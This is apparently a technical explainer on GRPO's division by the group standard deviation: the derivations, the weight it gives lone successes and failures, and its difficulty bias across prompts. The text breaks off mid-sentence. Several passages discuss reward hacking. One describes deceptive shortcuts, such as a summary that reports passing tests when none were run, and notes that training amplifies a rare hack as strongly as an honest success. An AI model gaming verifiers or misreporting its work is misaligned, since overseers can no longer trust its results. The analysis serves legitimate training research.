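# Standard-deviation normalization in group-relative reinforcement learning and the overweighting of rare successes

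## How group-relative training turns rewards into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers use to train language models on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. The model answers the same question several times, an automatic check scores the answers, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. GRPO weights each answer by the difference between its score and the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the check accepts only one of sixteen attempts, this division roughly quadruples the weight on the successful attempt. The larger weight can help the model learn from a success that it might not repeat for a long time, but it also strengthens the update when the attempt reached the right answer by luck or by exploiting a fault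 in the check.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Training changes this distribution by adjusting the model's parameters. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy or, for a model that uses tools, one complete sequence of actions.

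A verifier scores the rollout, and this score is the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) divides such checks into three kinds: comparing an answer with a known correct one, running code to see whether it passes, and testing whether the output obeys a constraint such as a required format. DeepSeek used checks like these to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A mathematics answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and programs for competition problems had to pass a hidden set of test cases. These accuracy checks did not constrain the reasoning that led to the answer. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags, so the total rewards were not strictly 0 or 1, but the arithmetic is simplest when they are.

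### From a reward to a change in the model

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which for a 0-or-1 verifier is simply the success rate, p. The obvious method would be to work out how p changes as each parameter changes and then move the parameters uphill. A unit test has no slope to follow, though: it passes or it fails. The way round this is that the verifier's verdict on a given text does not depend on the parameters at all. Only the probability of producing the text does. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces the rollout $y$, and $R(y)$ for its reward. Since the gradient of $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta$ times the gradient of its logarithm,

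$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. Training samples some rollouts, computes this direction for each, multiplies it by the rollout's reward, and moves the parameters along the average.

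This method is correct on average but very noisy in practice. If the verifier gave a reward of 11 for a success and 10 for a failure, the task would be the same, but every sampled rollout would get a strong upward push, including the failures, and the small difference between good and bad rollouts would emerge only after a great many samples. Subtracting a reference level, called the baseline, from every reward before multiplying reduces this noise. With a baseline of 10, the pushes return to 1 and 0, and a baseline between the two rewards also gives failures a downward push.

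Subtracting a baseline $b$ does not bias the result, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0.$$

The one condition is that the baseline must be independent of the rollout whose reward it adjusts, as *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) states in its derivation.

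The advantage is the number left after these adjustments, and it multiplies the rollout's gradient. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger effect the further the advantage is from zero. In the most common form of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so a rollout that goes through three wrong ideas before reaching the right answer gets credit for those ideas too.

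### The procedure

GRPO compares each of the sixteen attempts with a baseline computed from the whole group. It follows five steps for each prompt.

1. Sample G rollouts from the current policy. DeepSeek used 16 per question for R1 and 64 in the earlier work that introduced the algorithm.
2. Score each rollout, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each of them. With one success in sixteen the mean is 1/16, so the success is left with 15/16 and every failure with −1/16.
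4. Divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, that is, the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. Here it is about 0.24, and the division turns 15/16 into about 3.9 and −1/16 into about −0.26.
5. Update the policy with these advantages, while limiting how far any rollout's probability can move.

In symbols, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

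and training adjusts $\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the rollout's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. It starts at 1 and changes as the policy is updated. The clip function limits the ratio to the range between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If a rollout has a positive advantage, raising its probability brings no further gain once the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$, and the rollout stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens to a rollout with a negative advantage once the ratio falls to $1-\varepsilon$. The last term is a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures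 how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually an earlier copy of the model.

Clipping is a loose safeguard against oversized advantages. It acts only after the probability has moved, so the first update on a fresh batch applies the full advantage. If the trainer makes just one update per batch, clipping never acts. The bound can also be very wide, as in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, where DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets a probability grow elevenfold before clipping applies.

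When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the centred rewards and the standard deviation are all zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) does, which makes the advantages zero. Such a group produces no reward-driven update, whether the model has mastered the problem or can't solve it at all, so these updates come only from groups with mixed rewards.

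### Where the division came from

Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a less resource-intensive variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that most developers then used. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This network is typically about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well when the reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO does not use a value model. Shao and colleagues also argued that scoring answers relative to others in their group suits reward models, the networks that then supplied most rewards, because developers usually train these models on comparisons between answers to the same question. With GRPO, their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH,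 a benchmark of competition problems.

These reasons support using a group, but not dividing by its standard deviation. Where Shao and colleagues define the advantage, they present the division as part of normalizing the rewards and give no separate argument for it. In one of their experiments, GRPO beat a simpler method that reinforces all correct answers equally and ignores wrong ones. But GRPO differs from that method in several ways, including that it penalizes failures, so the result doesn't show that the division helps.

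One plausible reason DeepSeek divided by the standard deviation is that its rewards originally came from a trained reward model, whose scores have no natural unit. Dividing puts rewards for different questions on a common scale. Rewards from a 0-or-1 verifier are already on a common scale, but DeepSeek kept the formula when it moved to rule-based rewards for R1's reasoning tasks. Much of the debate about the division concerns this second setting.

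Other researchers have since offered reasons for dividing by the standard deviation. *Don't Peek at the Answer* says the purpose of standardizing the rewards is to reduce variance. Mroueh cites experience with PPO, where several implementers found that rescaling advantages to a standard mean and variance helped keep training stable. DeepSeek itself has dropped the division, and the advantage in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is just the reward minus the group mean. Both versions were in use in 2026, often under the same name, so a report that somebody trained a model "with GRPO" is not enough to tell whether they divided by the standard deviation.

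### Why subtracting the mean is harmless and dividing is not

The centred advantage is the result of step 3, reward minus group mean. It seems to break the rule about baselines, because the group mean includes the reward of the rollout being evaluated. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this by using the mean reward of the other G−1 rollouts. Kool and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to language models under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the gradient estimate stays exactly unbiased because each rollout's own reward is excluded from its baseline.

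The two turn out to be nearly the same thing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short proof. Let $b_i$ be the leave-one-out baseline for rollout $i$. The rewards of the whole group then sum to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, so the group mean is that sum divided by G, and

$$r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

In the group of sixteen, the lone success has a leave-one-out advantage of 1, since all the others failed, and a centred advantage of 15/16. Each failure has a leave-one-out advantage of −1/15 and a centred advantage of −1/16. The centred advantage is 15/16 of the leave-one-out advantage for every rollout and every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels the difference. Training on the centred advantage therefore still performs gradient ascent on the average success rate, as plain policy gradient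 does.

No learning rate can cancel the division by the standard deviation, because its effect differs from group to group. With one success in sixteen, it multiplies every centred advantage by about 4.1, and with eight successes in sixteen, by 2. Bay and Yearick conclude that the division is the only step in building the advantage that changes what training optimizes. In a textbook, Lambert describes GRPO-style training as differing from RLOO mainly in its KL term and clipping. That is fair for the version without the division, but it misses the most consequential difference for the version with it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues had already objected to the resulting uneven weighting of questions, which they called a difficulty bias.

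### Rewards earned the wrong way, and why rare ones matter

The formula for $A_i$ does not depend on how a rollout got its reward. A reward hack is a rollout that earns the reward without doing the intended task, for example by submitting a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints stored outputs. A deceptive shortcut is a reward hack that works by making the grader or overseer believe that the model did the task, for example with a closing summary that reports successful tests when the model ran none. This definition does not require that the model intend to deceive. If a hack is the only rewarded rollout among sixteen, its advantage is 3.9, the same as an honest solution would have received.

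DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of R1's reasoning tasks, arguing that policies find ways to exploit them during long training. In the final stage, it used them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Rule-based verifiers are harder to exploit but not immune. Mroueh cites a 2024 experiment by Lambert and colleagues in which a policy exploited verifiable constraints when the KL penalty was weak.

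A hack that appears once in several hundred rollouts can still matter because training samples so many of them. Each step for R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. A strategy that the policy used once in 512 rollouts, whatever the question, would turn up about once per step. Growth also compounds, so thirty successive rises of 20 per cent would take a probability from 1 in 512 to nearly one in two. The same arithmetic makes the method useful, since a good strategy can start out just as rare.

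That growth is possible, but experiments do not always find it. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation, using 32 attempts per theorem and a proof checker as the verifier. They then compared the probability of each correct proof before and after training. Correct proofs that were already likely tended to become more likely, while the least likely ones almost never did. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, because the objective should, if anything, favour unlikely proofs. However, they measured the probability of exact proof texts. Many different rollouts can share a strategy, so it can become more common even when a particular proof that uses it does not become more likely.

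## How large an update a lone success receives

When every reward is 0 or 1, a rollout's advantage depends only on whether it succeeded, the group size G, and the group's success count k.

### The advantages in closed form

The group's mean reward is $k/G$. Each of the k successes lies $1-k/G$ above the mean and each of the $G-k$ failures lies $k/G$ below it, so the average squared distance from the mean is

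$$\sigma^2 = \frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)^2 + \frac{G-k}{G}\Big(\frac{k}{G}\Big)^2 = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}.$$

Dividing the two distances by $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ gives

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

For a lone success k is 1, so its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, and each failure around it gets $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) score successes +1 and failures −1 in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* and arrive at the same two expressions, because subtracting the mean cancels any shift in the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. A developer therefore can't reduce the weight of lone successes by giving half a point for a success instead of a whole one.

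Mroueh derived the large-group version in 2025. As G grows, $k/G$ approaches the success rate p, and the advantage of a success approaches $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. In real groups, the group size caps the advantage. For a success that the policy produces once in 10,000 attempts, the formula gives an advantage of about 100, but a lone success in a group of sixteen gets 3.87 however improbable it was. Chance can also push the advantage above the formula's value. If the policy solves a prompt one time in five, the formula gives 2, but about 11% of groups of sixteen will contain exactly one success, and that success gets 3.87.

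| Group size G | Lone success | Each failure beside it | Lone success, sample standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.47 |
| 16 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.75 |
| 64 | 7.94 | −0.13 | 7.88 |

The last column uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by $G-1$ instead of $G$, a change known as Bessel's correction. This is the default in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. With it, a lone success gets an advantage of $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$. At a fixed group size, every advantage shrinks by the same factor, about 3% at $G = 16$, so the relative weights of rollouts don't change. The common optimizer Adam scales its steps to the typical size of recent gradients, so it absorbs a global rescaling of this kind, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. The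 balance between the reward term and the KL penalty still shifts slightly.

### How much of the weight comes from the division

In a group of sixteen with eight successes, each success has an advantage of 1, so a lone success in a group of that size weighs 3.87 times as much. Wang and colleagues, who study successes that a model guesses, make this comparison and attribute the whole factor to GRPO's advantage formula. Without division by the standard deviation, a lone success would still weigh 1.875 times as much, which is about half of the factor on a multiplicative scale.

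Subtracting the group mean already gives a lone success a larger advantage (0.94) than a success in the evenly split group (0.5), a ratio of 1.9. Dividing by the standard deviation then multiplies the first by 4.13 and the second by 2, which increases the ratio by a factor of 2.07, to 3.9.

Group size affects the two contributions very differently. Centring makes a lone success count $2(G-1)/G$ times as much as a success in a split group, which never reaches 2. The division's contribution is $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$ and has no upper limit:

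- 1.15 at G = 4
- 1.51 at G = 8
- 2.07 at G = 16
- 4.03 at G = 64

Li, Jiang and colleagues, who train language models to recommend films, books and music, use groups of eight and call the division harmless for 0-or-1 rewards. They argue that the sample standard deviation of a mixed group of eight always lies between 0.354 and 0.535, so the division changes relative weights by at most a factor of 1.51. Their description is reasonable for groups of eight but much less so for groups of 64, the size DeepSeek used when it introduced the algorithm.

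### From one rollout to the whole prompt

An advantage of 3.87 is the weight on one rollout. The update for the prompt averages over all sixteen, and the fifteen failures have small weights. To find the total, write $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$ for the gradient of rollout i, $\bar{s}_+$ for the mean gradient of the successes and $\bar{s}_-$ for the mean gradient of the failures. Before any clipping, the prompt's update is

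$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i s_i = \frac{1}{G}\left(k\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar{s}_+ - (G-k)\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;\bar{s}_-\right).$$

Both coefficients inside the brackets equal $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, so

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) had proved it some months earlier as a lemma in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) separately derives that the gradient's size scales with the standard deviation of the rewards. The identity is exact for 0-or-1 rewards at the first update after sampling, with the KL penalty left out. It also holds under the common practice of dividing each rollout's gradient by its length, provided $s_i$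 then stands for the average gradient per token.

Centring alone makes the update proportional to $\sigma^2$. Dividing by σ removes one factor, so the final update is proportional to σ. The table gives the values for a group of sixteen.

| Successes k | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Prompt multiplier with the division (σ) | Prompt multiplier without it (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
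| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

So a lone success has nearly four times the weight of a success in an evenly split group, but its prompt has about half the multiplier. The lone success has an advantage of 3.87, while the split group's eight successes have an advantage of 1 each, for a total of 8. Without division by the standard deviation, the lone-success prompt would have less than a quarter of the split prompt's multiplier. The division therefore roughly doubles the relative influence of a prompt with one success, but never raises it above that of an evenly split prompt.

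How far the parameters move depends on the length of $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ as well as on the multiplier. Bay and Yearick describe σ as the length of the update, which is true in their simulation because each prompt has a single parameter and the difference always equals 1. In a language model, the difference tends to be longer when $\bar{s}_+$ comes from one rollout, because averaging over several would cancel the parts of their gradients that they do not have in common.

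### One rollout sets the direction

A sum of squares shows how heavily the update depends on that one rollout. In any mixed group,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = k\cdot\frac{G-k}{k} + (G-k)\cdot\frac{k}{G-k} = G.$$

When advantages are normalized by the population standard deviation, their squares sum to $G$ in a group of $G$ responses. A lone success contributes $G-1$ of this total, so its share is $(G-1)/G$, or 94% in a group of sixteen. Li, Jiang and colleagues show that the total is $G-1$ with the sample standard deviation, but the share is the same.

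The lone success dominates less when absolute advantages are summed without squaring. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) proves that the absolute advantages of the successes and of the failures have equal totals, so the lone success weighs 3.87 and the fifteen failures together also weigh 3.87. Squared advantages are a better measure of the noise in the update. If the gradients of different rollouts vary independently around their averages, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of that rollout's advantage. The random parts of the fifteen small failure terms then largely cancel, while the random part of the single large success term remains.

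Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues turn this into a formula. They train a model to recover from corrupted reasoning: one copy of its behaviour plants a plausible error in a partly written solution, and the other has to notice the error and still reach the right answer. Early in training the model almost never recovers, so a group that contains any success will usually contain just one. Let $\Sigma_+$ be the covariance of the gradients among successful rollouts, which measures how much they vary from one to the next, and $\Sigma_-$ the same for failures. Given k successes, the covariance of the prompt's update is

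$$\mathrm{Cov}(g \mid k) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{\Sigma_+}{k} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{G-k}\right).$$

When k is 1, nothing reduces $\Sigma_+$. The failure term, by contrast, shrinks fifteenfold in a group of sixteen. To compare the noise with the useful part of the update, let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the expected gradients of a success and a failure. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is then

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(k) = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)/k + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)/(G-k)},$$

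where the trace, tr, adds up the variances in all directions. If successes and failures vary equally, the signal-to-noise ratio of an evenly split group of sixteen is about 2.1 times that of a group with a lone success. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues state that the ratio rises with k, but their proof considers only the success term. The failure term grows as failures become scarce, and with equal variances the ratio peaks at an even split and then falls.

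The factor $\sigma^2$ cancels from this ratio because the division scales every advantage in the group by the same factor, so it enlarges signal and noise together. Centring alone would also produce the 94% share. The division matters when the trainer combines many groups in one batch. Without it, the squared advantages of a group of sixteen sum to 0.94 for a lone success and 4 for an even split; with it, both sums are 16. In a batch with equal numbers of the two kinds of group, the division therefore raises the lone-success groups' share of the squared weight from 19% to half. If gradients vary about equally across prompts, those are also their shares of the batch's noise.

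For a language model, this noise is everything in the successful rollout that didn't contribute to its success, such as a turn of phrase, an abandoned approach, or an unusual layout. Every token in that rollout gets the advantage of 3.87. When eight rollouts succeed, a habit that appears in only one of them gets an eighth of the total positive weight, while steps that all eight share get all of it. Other prompts in the batch and later training steps average out much of the noise, but before those later steps, the lone success has already shifted the policy that generates the next rollouts.

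A single success is no more representative in a larger group, but its share of the squared weight rises from 15/16 in a group of 16 to 63/64 in a group of 64. More rollouts help by making a second or third success more likely. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues instead raise the success rate. They show the model both the original passage and the corrupted one, have it generate a repair, and train it to reproduce that repair from the corrupted version alone. They derive their noise formula by assuming that rollouts are independent given their rewards.

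### A lone failure among successes

The formulas treat success and failure symmetrically. When fifteen of sixteen rollouts succeed, the failure gets an advantage of −3.87, each success gets 0.26, and the prompt's multiplier is again 0.24. The policy then learns mainly from the one failed rollout, with no other failures to average it with.

This case becomes common as a model improves. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO on the MATH problems and recorded the advantages during training. As accuracy rose, most rollouts ended up with small positive advantages. Failures became rarer and their advantages more strongly negative, so the largest individual weights late in training went to failed rollouts.

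The effects on the policy are less symmetrical than the advantages themselves. A large positive advantage makes a particular text more likely, while a large negative advantage makes one less likely without indicating which of the many alternatives should become more likely. The only indication comes from the fifteen successes, which each have an advantage of 0.26.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, report an experiment suggesting that a few failures among successes can teach a model something. They used only about 4,300 MATH problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training, which gave ordinary GRPO little training signal. They then asked the model to write deliberately wrong solutions and put two into each group of eight. By the formulas above, each wrong solution gets an advantage of about −1.7 and each of the six correct ones about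 0.6. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 31.5 over eight benchmarks, compared with 28.9 after ordinary GRPO on the same problems. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 41.2 and 38.7.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the size of the advantage alone could produce the gain. They kept the eight correct rollouts and added two or three zeros to the list of rewards before computing the mean and standard deviation. This gave every correct rollout an advantage of about 0.5 or 0.6, with no failed text to contrast it with. The smaller model scored slightly higher than with ordinary GRPO, reaching 29.2 with two zeros and 30.7 with three. The larger model did worse than with ordinary GRPO, scoring 32.9 and 35.9 against 38.7. For the larger model at least, the gain came from the content of the failures, not from larger advantages. The experiment does not isolate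 the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, and wrong solutions that a model writes on request may differ from its natural mistakes.

### What the small constant and the clip leave unchanged

The small constant in the denominator barely lowers an advantage of 3.87. Li, Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.0001, and the smallest standard deviation that a mixed group of sixteen can have is 0.24, so adding the constant lowers the advantage by about 0.04%. It matters in a silent group, one whose rewards are all equal. Mroueh adds the constant to the variance, under the square root, and also needs it to guarantee that the success rate has a fixed point under repeated GRPO updates.

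A much larger constant in the denominator, such as 0.1, would reduce the weight of a lone success in a group of sixteen from 3.9 to 3.3 times that of a success in a split group. As the constant grows further, the ratio approaches the 1.9 that centring alone produces. A developer could in principle use the constant to choose any point between full division and none, but at the usual values it only prevents division by zero.

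The other candidate is the clip, which acts on the probability ratio ρ and not on the advantage. Mroueh's rewriting of the objective makes the limitation easy to see. For a positive advantage, the clipped term is

$$A\cdot\min(\rho,\;1+\varepsilon),$$

where the advantage sits outside the cap. With ε = 0.2, the term stops growing at 1.2 × 3.87 for a lone success and at 1.2 × 1 for a success in a split group, and the ratio between them is still 3.87.

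Clipping can narrow the gap when the trainer makes several updates on the same batch. A rollout with a large advantage tends to reach the cap in fewer updates and then stop contributing, while one with a smaller advantage keeps contributing. The size of this effect depends on the number of updates and on ε.

Clipping limits the update from a lone failure even less. With a negative advantage the clipped term is $A\cdot\max(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon)$, which has a floor on the ratio but no ceiling. If updates from other rollouts make the failed text more likely, ρ rises above 1 and the weight on its gradient, ρ times the advantage, grows beyond 3.87 in magnitude. Clipping also doesn't help with the noise. It can shrink or remove a rollout's contribution, but as Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues observe, it can't add successes to the group for the update to average over.

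## How the division changes the weight of hard and easy prompts

A training batch contains many prompts, and the trainer adds up their updates. GRPO divides by a different standard deviation for each prompt, so the division changes how much the prompts count relative to one another. Researchers describe this effect using different quantities, so some correctly say the division favours very hard and very easy prompts, while others correctly say prompts of medium difficulty still get the largest updates.

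### The difficulty-bias claim

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* raised this objection in March 2025. If a policy almost always solves a question or almost always fails it, the rewards in that question's group barely vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation gives the question extra weight. Rescaling advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but implementers usually divide by one standard deviation computed over the whole batch, which doesn't change the questions' relative weights.

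Liu and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which removes the division by the standard deviation. It also removes GRPO's division of each rollout's contribution by its length, which penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with each method, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers, probably because of the change in length normalization. The experiment changed both normalizations at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the difficulty bias, and the case for that bias is mathematical.

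### What training maximizes with and without the division

Suppose the group is so large that its mean reward equals the success rate p and its standard deviation equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Policy gradient with p as the baseline gives the gradient of the success rate:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The standard deviation is the same for every rollout in the group, so it comes out of the average:

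$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

The last step is the chain rule, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Training with the division therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, instead of the average of $p$. Davis and Recht, in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, both derived this result in October 2025. The derivation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

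The arcsine function rises from 0 to π as p goes from 0 to 1, and it is steepest at the two ends. Raising a prompt's success rate from 0 to 5% produces 14% of the total increase, while raising it from 47.5% to 52.5% produces only 3%.

Statisticians have used this function for decades as a variance-stabilizing transform. The standard error of a success rate estimated from G attempts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$, which is largest at p = 1/2 and smaller near 0 and 1. After the arcsine transform, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{G}$ for any p. The division therefore makes a gain in success rate count roughly in proportion to how easy it is to detect with a fixed number of attempts. A rise from 1% to 2% is easier to detect than a rise from 50% to 51%, and it counts about four times as much.

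The slope of the objective is the difficulty weight, meaning the value that training places on a small gain in success rate:

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The prompt's weight equals 2 at a success rate of p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. Without the division, it is 1 at every p. "Difficulty" here refers only to how often the verifier accepts the policy's answers, so a prompt counts as hard if acceptance is rare, even when the few accepted answers are reward hacks.

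Other training rules give hard prompts even more weight. Davis and Recht show that averaging the gradients of the correct answers and ignoring the wrong ones performs gradient ascent on a function close to the logarithm of p, with a difficulty weight of about 1/p. A gain at p = 0.05 then counts ten times as much as one at p = 0.5, compared with 2.3 times under GRPO. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives a function close to the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a ratio of 5.3.

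### When the choice of objective matters

Solving every prompt every time maximizes all these objectives. Davis and Recht point out that with a single training question, the choice of objective would not change the problem, because a policy that raises p also raises any increasing function of p. With many questions, the choice still wouldn't matter if the policy were flexible enough to solve them all and training ran until it did. They see no reason to prefer another function to p itself, and they compare the argument over GRPO's objective to the one over classifier loss functions, where the best choice depends on the task.

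Real policies share parameters across prompts, and real runs stop before every prompt is solved. Suppose an update would raise one prompt's success rate from 2% to 6% and lower another's from 50% to 45%. The average success rate would fall by half a percentage point, so training without the division would move the policy in the opposite direction. The average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ would rise, because the gain of 0.21 on the hard prompt is about twice the loss of 0.10 on the other. If a run ends early, the prompts left unsolved can also depend on which ones improved fastest, and Davis and Recht accept that the choice of function may affect the path training takes.

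When training includes a KL penalty, the difficulty weight multiplies the reward term but not the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. In the large-group limit, the division therefore multiplies the reward term by 2 on a prompt with p = 0.5 and by 4.6 on one with p = 0.05, while the penalty term stays the same. Compared with training on the centred advantage, a KL penalty of a given strength restrains the policy least on the prompts where it is rarely or almost always rewarded. Yao and colleagues argue that subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalizing does not solve this, because the penalty then changes the group's mean and standard deviation and so alters the objective.

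### A larger weight but a smaller update

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* appears to contradict the difficulty-bias claim. It proves that the absolute advantages in a group add up to $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ here is the success rate observed in the group. This total is largest when half the rollouts succeed, so the paper concludes that prompts of medium difficulty dominate training. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, reach the same conclusion by assuming that all successes in a group share one gradient and all failures share another.

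The difficulty weight is the value of one unit of improvement. The size of the update also depends on how much improvement a small change in the parameters can produce, and on a hard prompt that is very little. With $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the expected gradients of a success and a failure,

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Multiplying this by the difficulty weight gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, the large-group form of the prompt multiplier σ. Thrampoulidis and colleagues list the multipliers of the two methods, which both peak at the same value of $p$.

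| Success rate p | Multiplier without the division, p(1−p) | Difficulty weight | Multiplier with the division, √(p(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 10.1 | 0.10 |

The division raises the multiplier of a prompt at p = 0.05 from 19% to 44% of an evenly split prompt's, so evenly split prompts still have more influence. The values for p above 0.5 mirror those below it.

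The two sides use different standards for how much weight hard prompts should get. Liu and colleagues compare GRPO with plain gradient ascent on the success rate and find that it gives hard prompts too much weight. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* compares hard prompts with medium ones within GRPO and finds that the hard ones get too little, at least late in training. The algebra is correct on both sides, but because the standards differ, the proposed remedies change the weight of hard prompts in opposite directions.

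When a group of eight rollouts splits seven to one, only the rollout that differs from the rest gets a larger advantage than it would in an evenly split group. The average absolute advantage is 0.66, compared with 1 for an even split. Some accounts get this wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses the seven-to-one example but says that the division gives larger advantages to prompts whose rollouts nearly all succeed or nearly all fail than to evenly split ones.

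### Silent groups

A prompt also has to produce a mixed group before any weight can act on it. All G rollouts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

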